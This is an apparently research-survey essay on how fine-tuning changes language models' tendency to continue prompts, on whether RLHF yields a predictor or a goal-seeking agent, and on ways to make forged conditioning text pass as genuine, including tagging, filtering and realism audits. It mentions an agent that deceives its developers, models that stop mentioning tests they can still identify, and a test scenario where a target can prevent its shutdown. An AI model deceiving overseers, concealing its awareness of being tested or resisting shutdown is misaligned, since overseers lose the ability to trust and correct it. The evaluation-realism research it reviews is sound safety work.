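Most assistants also go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Each example is an instruction and its answer, set between the markers of a chat template and closed by an end token. The usual loss, which training tries to make small, is

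L = −Σ log P(Cⱼ | I, C₁, …, Cⱼ₋₁),

where I is the instruction and Cⱼ is the j-th token of the answer. The model reads the instruction but gets no penalty for predicting it badly. Nor does this loss directly discourage it from predicting how an instruction might continue. It only makes a further instruction unlikely in the place where an answer belongs.

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) added the instruction, but not the markers, to the loss, so that the model also learned to predict what the user would write. If fine-tuned models extended questions because they were too good at predicting users, this change should have made the problem worse.

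Fine-tuning can include the instructions in the loss as well as the answers. On AlpacaEval 1.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, this raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 4.4% to 9.8% with one training dataset. With LIMA as the training set, which has 1,030 carefully chosen examples, it made almost no difference (33.1% against 32.9%). The method helped most when the instructions were long and the answers short, or when there were few training examples. Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting, and they do not propose to replace ordinary fine-tuning.

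Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied how much the prompt and the answer each count in the training loss. They did 525 training runs, covering five models, three datasets and 35 combinations of weights. The usual combination, which gives the prompt no weight and the answer full weight, never had the best average score. Full weight on both was best in 1 of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. A low-to-moderate weight on the prompt and a moderate-to-high weight on the answer usually did best.

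This is weaker evidence against the usual loss than it sounds. If all 35 combinations were equally good, each would have a 65% chance of never coming first in 15 contests. The reported average gain of 6.55% is also inflated, because it compares the usual loss with whichever combination scored highest on the same benchmarks.

More surprisingly, they also found that a model trained to predict only prompts and never answers followed instructions better than the base model did in many cases, though not all. If learning to predict what users write led directly to prompt continuation, this training should have made the model worse at following instructions.

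The markers probably explain this. They separate the two roles, so a model can learn to write good questions in the user's turn without becoming more likely to write them in the assistant's turn. But all these scores measure output quality, so a small increase in prompt continuation could easily go unnoticed if other answers improved.

### How little training makes a model answer

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, describe what one would expect a model to learn from fine-tuning. It should learn to respond to "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" rather than continue the pattern with a request for a cake recipe, and it should learn which kinds of text make desirable answers. The researchers then removed parts of the training to find out which were necessary.

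In one experiment, a base model was trained on 1,030 answers without their questions, with the user's turn left empty. In others, the model was trained on a single narrow task. Each resulting model's responses to general instructions were then compared with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against ordinary instruction tuning |
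|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% |
| Trained on answers without questions | 43.3% |
| Trained on maths word problems | 23.7% |
| Trained on poems | 22.9% |
| Trained on short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Trained on recipes | 14.6% |
| Trained on chess games | 2.1% |
| No training, three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

A model fine-tuned only on poetry could write a recipe in ordinary prose when asked for one, so the base model must already have encoded which answers belong to which questions. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability of an instruction's own answer with that of an answer to a different instruction. The base model gave a higher probability to the right answer in 80.4% of pairs, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model (77.4%). However, the base model gave both answers too little probability to produce either.

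The experiment with hand-written rules is the closest to Korbak and colleagues' formula. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probabilities by a second set of probabilities and rescaled the result, although they did this for each token rather than for whole outputs. One rule changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts, one discouraged repetition, and one made the end token more likely as the output grew. Removing the last rule lowered the win rate from 24.4% to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the others. A model that doesn't stop after a good answer may go on to the next question, which is also a form of prompt continuation.

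Some base models, like the Qwen models discussed earlier, have chat data in their pretraining, which would make these results less impressive. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included any instruction data. Training on answers alone raised its score from 4.7% to 43.7%.

These results make it more plausible that training also affects how models respond to unusual prompts. If training on poems leads a model to answer questions about American state names, the habit of answering is evidently broad. But a recipe differs from a poem only in subject, and base models have been trained on plenty of both. None of the tasks required the model to accept that something extraordinary had happened. The effect of training was also limited. The model trained on maths problems copied their format when a new question resembled them,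 and the chess model answered almost everything with a chess game.

### The question that remains

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a different use of fine-tuning, which is to condition a model on far more evidence than a prompt could hold. For example, a developer might use supervised fine-tuning to condition a model on a record of decades of research. But the developer would still have to ask a question, such as "Which of these approaches worked best?", and the model could extend the question instead of answering it.

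A model fine-tuned only on a body of research has seen no turn markers or example answers, so a bare question leaves it in much the same position as a base model. If the developer added the usual assistant training, the question would arrive in a user's turn, followed by a marker. To continue the question, the model would then have to write the continuation in the assistant's turn, where its training has made such text very rare.

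The forged record also brings back the problem of improbability. Training on it raises the probability of similar text, but the model could learn it as a description of the world, as fiction, or as material made up for training. Hubinger and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning mostly safe as long as the new data resembles pretraining data. They worry more about data selected for a purpose, because no real process of observing the world would produce such data. Their concern applies to a record forged to steer a model.

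Assistant training changes what a model predicts will follow a prompt. It does little to make the model treat a text as genuine and, if anything, does the reverse. The markers indicate that a user wrote the text, so w, the probability of the prompt hypothesis in the earlier calculation, is close to 1 for every input. Of the two steps in the failure, the model still recognises the prompt but no longer extends it.

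For most purposes that is enough. Someone who wants a translation doesn't care whether the model takes the request for a prompt. But someone who writes a fake press release about a cancer drug, to learn what a real one would say next, wants the model to predict the rest of the document. An assistant may instead summarise the press release, doubt it or offer to edit it, which are sensible replies to a user but not what Hubinger and colleagues' camera would show. If the user explicitly asks for a continuation, they get an assistant's idea of what the document would contain.

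### User turns written by fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models can still write prompts. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, gave two fine-tuned Llama 3 models only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models wrote a user's question and then an end token. Xu and colleagues repeated this and had the same models answer the questions, which produced 4 million instructions with responses. Over half of the questions in the larger model's dataset were requests for information. Others were requests for creative writing, advice, planning or help with maths, much like those of real users.

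The method reportedly works even for models whose fine-tuning excluded instructions from the loss. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models retain an implicit memory of the instructions, but leave the question open. The ability may also predate fine-tuning. A base model trained on many questions can generate one, and computing the loss only on answers creates little training pressure to lose that ability.

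The software prompted the model to write the user's turn, so these outputs aren't spontaneous failures. In ordinary use, the software inserts the marker for the assistant's turn instead and stops at the end token. Xu and colleagues' result shows that the model can still continue the user's text, and that a few tokens of format largely determine whether it does. A mistake in the template could therefore cause the same behavior even if none of the content is improbable.

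To get longer conversations, Xu and colleagues added the user's marker again after each answer. The models, especially the smaller one, then sometimes failed to write as the user. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) measured this in 11 open-weight models. Each model answered a question and then wrote the next user turn. A judge model counted that turn as a genuine follow-up if it reacted to something in the conversation.

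When writing the user's next turn at temperature zero, most models rarely produced a genuine follow-up, even if they answered questions well. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of a set of grade-school maths problems, and five of the eight Qwen3.5 models produced no genuine follow-ups to those problems. The failures included repeating the original question, posing a new task and carrying on as the assistant. In one case, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered a chemistry question and then, as the user, repeated it word for word, including the formatting instructions.

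Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 increased Qwen3.5-27B's rate of genuine follow-ups from 0% to 22% on the maths problems and from 1.5% to 35.9% on a set of difficult science questions. The rate for the larger of two gpt-oss models stayed at 0.1% on the maths problems.

Shekkizhar and colleagues count a repeated question or a new task as a failure because a real user would rarely write either at that point. These outputs are relevant to the prompt argument because they are more prompt text, and a new task after a finished one resembles GPT-3's list of topics to explain to a six-year-old. Fine-tuning has apparently moved the tendency to follow one request with another into the user's turn, which chat software never has the model write, rather than removing it.

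By contrast, when a model carries on as the assistant after an explicit marker for the user, its assistant training seems strong enough to override that marker. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this tendency because developers increasingly use language models to play the user when they test other systems. These simulated users are too cooperative and persist with a task when a real person would have given up.

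To find out how a model represents the user and assistant roles, Jeong and colleagues had it reflect on real chatbot conversations, once from each point of view. The average difference in activations between the two gives a direction from assistant to user. They then added this direction to Qwen3.5-9B's activations while it wrote requests to an assistant, without telling it to act as a user. A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how closely each request resembled a real user's message.

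| Steering at the eleventh layer | Average resemblance to a user |
|---|---|
| Towards the user | 3.76 |
| None | 1.51 |
| Towards the assistant | 1.05 |

Without steering, a request for help with flat-pack furniture listed the steps the help should include. Steering towards the user reduced the request to two short sentences. The direction also pointed modestly away from most of the traits that Jeong and colleagues associate with assistants, such as being cooperative and accommodating.

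So a fine-tuned model still represents the user's role separately, and this representation can influence its output, but the model strongly defaults to the assistant's role. That default should make prompt continuation rare in ordinary conversations. To study the rare cases, researchers could give a fine-tuned model an improbable press release and use Jeong and colleagues' direction to measure whether its activations shift towards the user's role as it begins to reply. If the shift preceded outputs that extended the press release as a user would, but not other bad outputs, this would be good evidence that the model had taken up the user's role.

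### Whether the result is still a predictor

All of this assumes that a fine-tuned model still predicts text under some condition. When the fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Hubinger and colleagues call this assumption the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, and they consider it plausible but uncertain. The main alternative is that the training produces an agent, a system that chooses outputs to pursue a goal.

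A conditioned predictor retains some tendency to extend a prompt wherever the base model's tendency was strong. An agent that pursued high reward would have little reason to extend the user's question, because doing so would score badly, so the failure might disappear entirely. Hubinger and colleagues would not welcome this, because an agent might deceive its developers to achieve its goal, and no choice of condition would reliably stop it.

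They describe two ways an agent could arise. The first could happen if the result of training depends heavily on where it starts. To predict people, a model needs some way to work out how to achieve goals. Reinforcement learning might first select the prediction of a very helpful agent, then discard everything except that agent's way of pursuing goals, since the model no longer has to predict anything else. The second could happen if training tends towards the simplest solution wherever it starts. A full description of the right helpful agent may be complicated, and a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what the evaluators want might take less to represent.

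Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the starting point matters, because developers start from a model they have reason to think is a predictor. Developers could also mix ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, or use a KL penalty, to keep the model capable of general prediction. Both would tend to preserve the base model's habits, including extending prompts, along with its abilities. Shi and colleagues found a similar conflict in supervised fine-tuning, where a KL penalty might have reduced overfitting but impaired the model's ability to follow instructions.

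Hewitt and colleagues' experiments fit the hypothesis well. If a few fixed changes to a base model's probabilities are enough to produce many reasonable answers, we don't need to suppose that light fine-tuning builds a new kind of system. But the experiments used about a thousand examples or fewer and no reinforcement learning, so they provide little evidence about a model after long training on rewards.

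Mode collapse is some evidence against the view that fine-tuned models are still predictors, because it is a systematic difference between them and the ideal predictor. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a predictor could come to produce a narrower range of outputs without becoming an agent. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to anything that people write, so the model spreads its probability widely. Reinforcement learning penalises it for writing things that people dislike, and it can avoid those while rarely producing many of the outputs that people would have liked. The researchers still worry that there may be other, less visible differences.

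Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition they have imposed. Training for helpfulness could produce a model that predicts a very helpful AI, an AI that pretends to be helpful, or helpful text from any source. All three score well in training but can respond differently to the forged press release. A model that predicts a helpful AI might object that no drug cures every patient with pancreatic cancer, while one that predicts helpful text might supply a convincing description of the trial. Neither response would extend the prompt, but only the second would be close to what the user wanted.

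Researchers could partly test Korbak and colleagues' formula by giving the same ordinary and extraordinary texts, in the same format, to a base model and a version of it trained with a known reward model and a known β. For each text, they would compare how often the two models answer and how often they extend the prompt. If training works like conditioning, the change in the log odds of answering rather than extending should equal the difference in reward between the two divided by β, even on texts the base model rarely answers. If the trained model answered both kinds of text equally often, although the rewards were the same for both and the base model's answer rates were far apart, the formula would be wrong for that model, and prompt continuation would be less of a concern than the formula implies. That result would not show that the model had become an agent, since a predictor that had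 learned to answer prompts in general would behave the same way.

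## Making the conditioning text pass as genuine

A user who wants to know how a real press release would continue, not how an assistant would reply to one, can try to make the model treat the text as genuine. In the earlier invented example, the odds were 10 to 1 that an extraordinary research report was a prompt rather than a genuine document. Users can lower those odds by changing the text they supply, and developers by changing the training data. Hubinger and colleagues propose remedies of both kinds, though they doubt that any will reliably keep a capable model from recognising a prompt.

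### Choosing a less improbable condition

The simplest remedy is to ask for a less extraordinary report. If the new report is 100 times more probable as genuine text and equally probable as a prompt, the odds that the text is a prompt fall to 1 to 10, and the probability falls from 91% to 9%. For example, the press release about a cancer drug could report that 10% of patients are free of the disease after a year, instead of 100%.

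The model then predicts more ordinary work. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a model only predicts the present, users can only get work that somebody could plausibly do now, even if the model is capable of more. This is a serious limit for them, because they want research much better than what exists.

Developers could instead make the same condition more plausible to the model. One option is to remove from the training data whatever makes it implausible, such as articles that contradict it. This fails if the model learns to predict the filtering itself. Another option is to train on text in date order, so the model always predicts text later than anything it has seen. A prompt with a future date would then resemble its usual task. But the model would mostly practise predicting text written very soon after what it has already seen, which may not prepare it for a text dated decades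 ahead.

### Adding observations and leaving others out

A user can also surround the report with corroborating text, such as news coverage and independent analysis. As the earlier calculation showed, this helps only if genuine sources include such details more often than prompt writers do. Hubinger and colleagues expect enough extra observations to rule out fiction and parody, but they don't claim this for the prompt hypothesis.

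The closest test comes from research on making safety tests realistic. Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and any software, while the model under test, the target, responds. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had the auditor build its scenarios from real code, real tool definitions and real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). They then showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test. It would be 50% if the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

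Using real material raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in 50 coding tests. When the judge identified a test correctly, it called the transcript "too clean" much less often if the auditor had used real material. But it mentioned inconsistent software output slightly more often, probably because the auditor had trouble keeping track of a more complicated scenario.

Real material is also not always available. A user can attach a real bibliography to a forged report, but there are no real referee comments on a proof that nobody has written. Kissane and colleagues found little improvement in chat scenarios, where the auditor wrote its own messages and used real ones only as inspiration.

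The user can leave out a detail that is impossible to forge, such as a complete camera frame from the future, but the omission may look suspicious. In the earlier example, each suspicious omission multiplied the odds by five, so two would raise them from 10:1 to 250:1. The user also has to identify every detail that the model could check, which Hubinger and colleagues consider tricky.

They suggest a more radical version for inputs that contradict themselves. A user could condition on a second model labeling a picture as containing a dog, instead of showing the model the picture itself. For text, the user could condition on a classifier labeling a document as a report of a successful drug trial, and have the model write the whole document, so there would be no forged opening to detect. But the user would have to generate documents until the classifier accepted one, which would take about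 a billion attempts if one document in a billion met the condition. Fine-tuning might produce such a document faster, but it has the problems described in the previous section.

### Filtering the input with a second model

Developers could train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell genuine text from prompts, and then use only inputs that it classifies as genuine. Hubinger and colleagues note that the discriminator must be accurate and at least as good as the main model at telling the two apart. Otherwise the main model will still identify some of those inputs as prompts.

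Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) includes a similar filter. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it, and requests a rewrite if the action is too implausible. The classifier is an existing model given written instructions, not one trained for the purpose. Among the Claude models, the rate at which targets said they were being tested fell by a median of 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with rewritten scenario instructions and 47.3% with both. These drops are relative, so a model that had mentioned testing in 20% of transcripts would still mention it in about 13% after a 37.2% drop.

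The classifier could remove clues such as inconsistent software output, but it had to leave the unusual authority or secret information that many scenarios need in order to test anything. As a side effect, the changes made opportunities to misbehave so inconspicuous that some targets missed them.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the target model as the critic, so the critic should be as good as the target at detecting unrealistic actions. For each action, the auditor wrote four candidates and revised each one twice in response to the copy's criticism. The copy then chose the most realistic candidate. The table gives the realism win rate, as judged by another copy of the target.

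| Target | Standard Petri | With criticism and selection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Most of the benefit came from the criticism. On Sonnet 4.6, choosing the best of several unrevised candidates barely raised the win rate, while 16 rounds of revision to a single candidate raised it from 9% to 34%. A discriminator that only accepts or rejects inputs therefore looks less promising, since it can't help if every candidate has a flaw.

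The more realistic tests also strayed further from the intended scenario. With the method in the table, GPT-5.5's score for how closely the tests followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that realism also improved in scenarios where this score hardly changed, so straying from the instructions doesn't explain all of the gains. Still, a user who revises a forged report in the same way may end up with a more believable report of a less useful result.

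The forged text passed as genuine less often with more capable models. In a variant with Claude Opus 4.7 as the auditor, 11 rounds of revision raised the win rate from 66% to 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 12% to 35% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 3% to 11% for Opus 4.7. The score for remarks about being tested fell to 2% or less for all three, so Opus 4.7 had almost stopped mentioning tests that it could still identify when asked. A user who checks only whether a model comments on a forged text could easily conclude, wrongly, that the forgery had worked.

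Another approach is to use genuine text. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, kept the beginning of each and had a new model write the next reply. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that rates of evaluation awareness were close to those in ordinary use. But this approach works only for conditions that someone has already encountered.

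*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a compromise in which an auditor continues a real session with invented turns. The experimenters compare the win rate of each continuation with that of the original session, and the difference shows how much the invented turns reduce realism. Researchers could apply the same design to the prompt argument by adding one extraordinary paragraph to a real article and measuring how much less genuine the article looks.

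### Tagging training text with its source

Developers could also tag every training document with its date and web address. A user could then condition on a future date or the address of a reliable source. Hubinger and colleagues suggest putting the tags between special tokens at random points in the text. The user could then have the model generate a tag to see what date and address it predicts for a text.

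Suppose a medical journal's address is 50 times as common on genuine reports of this kind as on prompts. Adding it divides the odds that the text is a prompt by 50, from 10:1 to 1:5, so the probability falls from 91% to 17%. If prompt writers add the address as often as genuine reports carry it, the probability stays at 91%.

To prevent this, Hubinger and colleagues recommend that developers commit to training only on genuine tags and make that commitment as obvious to the model as possible. Users could still forge tags in their prompts. If the model's camera covers only the training data, a tag is good evidence no matter who typed it, because false tags never occur there. If the camera also covers live inputs, the model has to consider that a user may have typed the address. In the earlier table, such a model started with odds of 100,000,000 to 1 against the extraordinary report, and a tag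 with a factor of 50 would still leave 2,000,000 to 1. Tags are therefore most useful for ruling out prompts in the training data, and much less useful if the model has learned the wrong camera.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. For the first 90% of training, they put the domain name of each document's website before the document. They left out the domain names for the remaining 10% so that the models would also work without them. The loss excluded the domain names, so the models learned which text follows a domain name but were not trained to predict which domain name belongs to a text.

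A tagged model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match the tagged one, so the tags reduced the data required by a third.

Gao and colleagues could also steer the models with the tags. The table gives the tagged model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, with different addresses before the question and no worked examples.

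| Address before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts | 53.6% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 60.9% |

Adding Wikipedia's web address to the prompt made toxic output rarer. Even addresses that Gao and colleagues made up for each benchmark helped slightly, raising the average score of the model trained with address tags from 56.7% to 57.2%. The ordinary model's average hardly changed (55.7% to 55.8%), so the effect seems to depend on training with the tags.

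Made-up addresses work, which is encouraging for a user who has to forge a tag, because the model does not need to have seen the address on real pages. But a trivia site's address can improve a model's answer to a trivia question without making the model treat the question as a genuine page from that site. The experiments measured how efficiently models learn and how well tags steer them, not how often models continue a prompt instead of answering it.

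In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, and the model did just as well on average. They tested this only for training efficiency, but random tags might also help because people who post prompts online can't add a tag they don't know. The tag would then stay rare on prompts in the training data, and the developer could still look it up and use it.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages and found that tags also have a drawback. Their grammars had five levels with two possible sets of rules at each, which gave 32 combinations. The tags identified the rules for none, one, three or all five levels, and half of the training strings carried them. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an untagged string and checked whether it could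 complete the string grammatically.

| Levels identified by tags in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Models trained with detailed tags failed almost completely when given only five symbols. At that point, probes of their activations identified the rules no better than chance. The models had evidently come to rely on the tags and were worse at inferring the source of a short text without them. With tags, the models predicted the strings much better, but without tags their average loss was about the same as that of a model trained without any. A user who supplies a tag should therefore benefit, but one who types a short question without a tag may get worse results than from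 an ordinary model.

Later studies disagree about which tags are useful. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores work as well as addresses if they are fine-grained enough, but that combining the two didn't help further. These results don't rule out a tag that only distinguishes prompts from documents. Such a tag would be very coarse, but it might steer the output even if it didn't speed up training.

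Gao and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could run the press-release experiment on them, comparing the same opening with a medical journal's web address, with the address of a site that collects prompts, and with no address. If tags work as Hubinger and colleagues hope, the journal's address should make prompt continuations rarer. The experiment would not settle whether tags work in assistants, because Gao and colleagues did not study how tags interact with fine-tuning.

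### Removing or labelling prompts in the training data

In the earlier table, reducing the share of prompts in the training data from one in 10,000 to one in a million lowered the odds for the extraordinary report from 10:1 to 1:10. For that reduction, developers would have to find and remove 99% of such prompts.

The prompts that matter most here, those that look like genuine reports, are also the hardest to filter out. A filter can easily recognise "Write a poem about autumn" as a prompt, but it may mistake the opening of a forged research report for a genuine one. If it found 99% of prompts overall but only half of those that look like reports, the odds that the extraordinary report is a prompt would fall only to 5:1, a probability of 83%.

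Labelling prompts would preserve the conversation logs that removal would delete. If developers labelled 99% of the prompts that look like reports, the model could treat a missing label as evidence that a text is genuine. The odds for an unlabelled extraordinary report would then be 1:10, the same as after removal. Web addresses would label some prompts automatically, because a database of prompts has its own address. In earlier work that Gao and colleagues cite, Korbak and others labelled training text with scores from a reward model. Including a high score in the prompt then led the model to produce text that people prefer.

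Neither method removes ordinary articles about people who query language models, so a general inductor could still infer that a user is typing.

### Why hiding the prompt may fail

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that forged text can reliably pass as genuine because checking text is easier than producing it, so a capable model may notice a flaw that no forger could avoid. The tests of realism suggest that current models can often detect fakes from much more obvious flaws. In coding scenarios, the judge relied on clues such as tidy transcripts and odd user behaviour.

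A scenario's events can also make it look artificial. In one of Kissane and colleagues' tests, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate was near 0% even with real material. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also tended to rate real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than real coding sessions, though Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. Genuine text can therefore look constructed because of its content, which supports part of the prompt argument, although harmful content is not the same as improbable content.

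However, these tests make detection easier than it would be in normal use, because the judge sees a real transcript beside the artificial one and knows that one of them is a test.

An imperfect disguise can still help. In the tag example, the probability of a prompt is 17%. If each output follows one hypothesis throughout, a user who samples five outputs would get only prompt continuations about once in 8,000 tries. At 91%, this would happen 62% of the time. Partial remedies are therefore worthwhile when the odds of a prompt are near 10 to 1. They would achieve little if the model assigns almost all its probability to a prompt, unless it predicts what would follow if the text were real.
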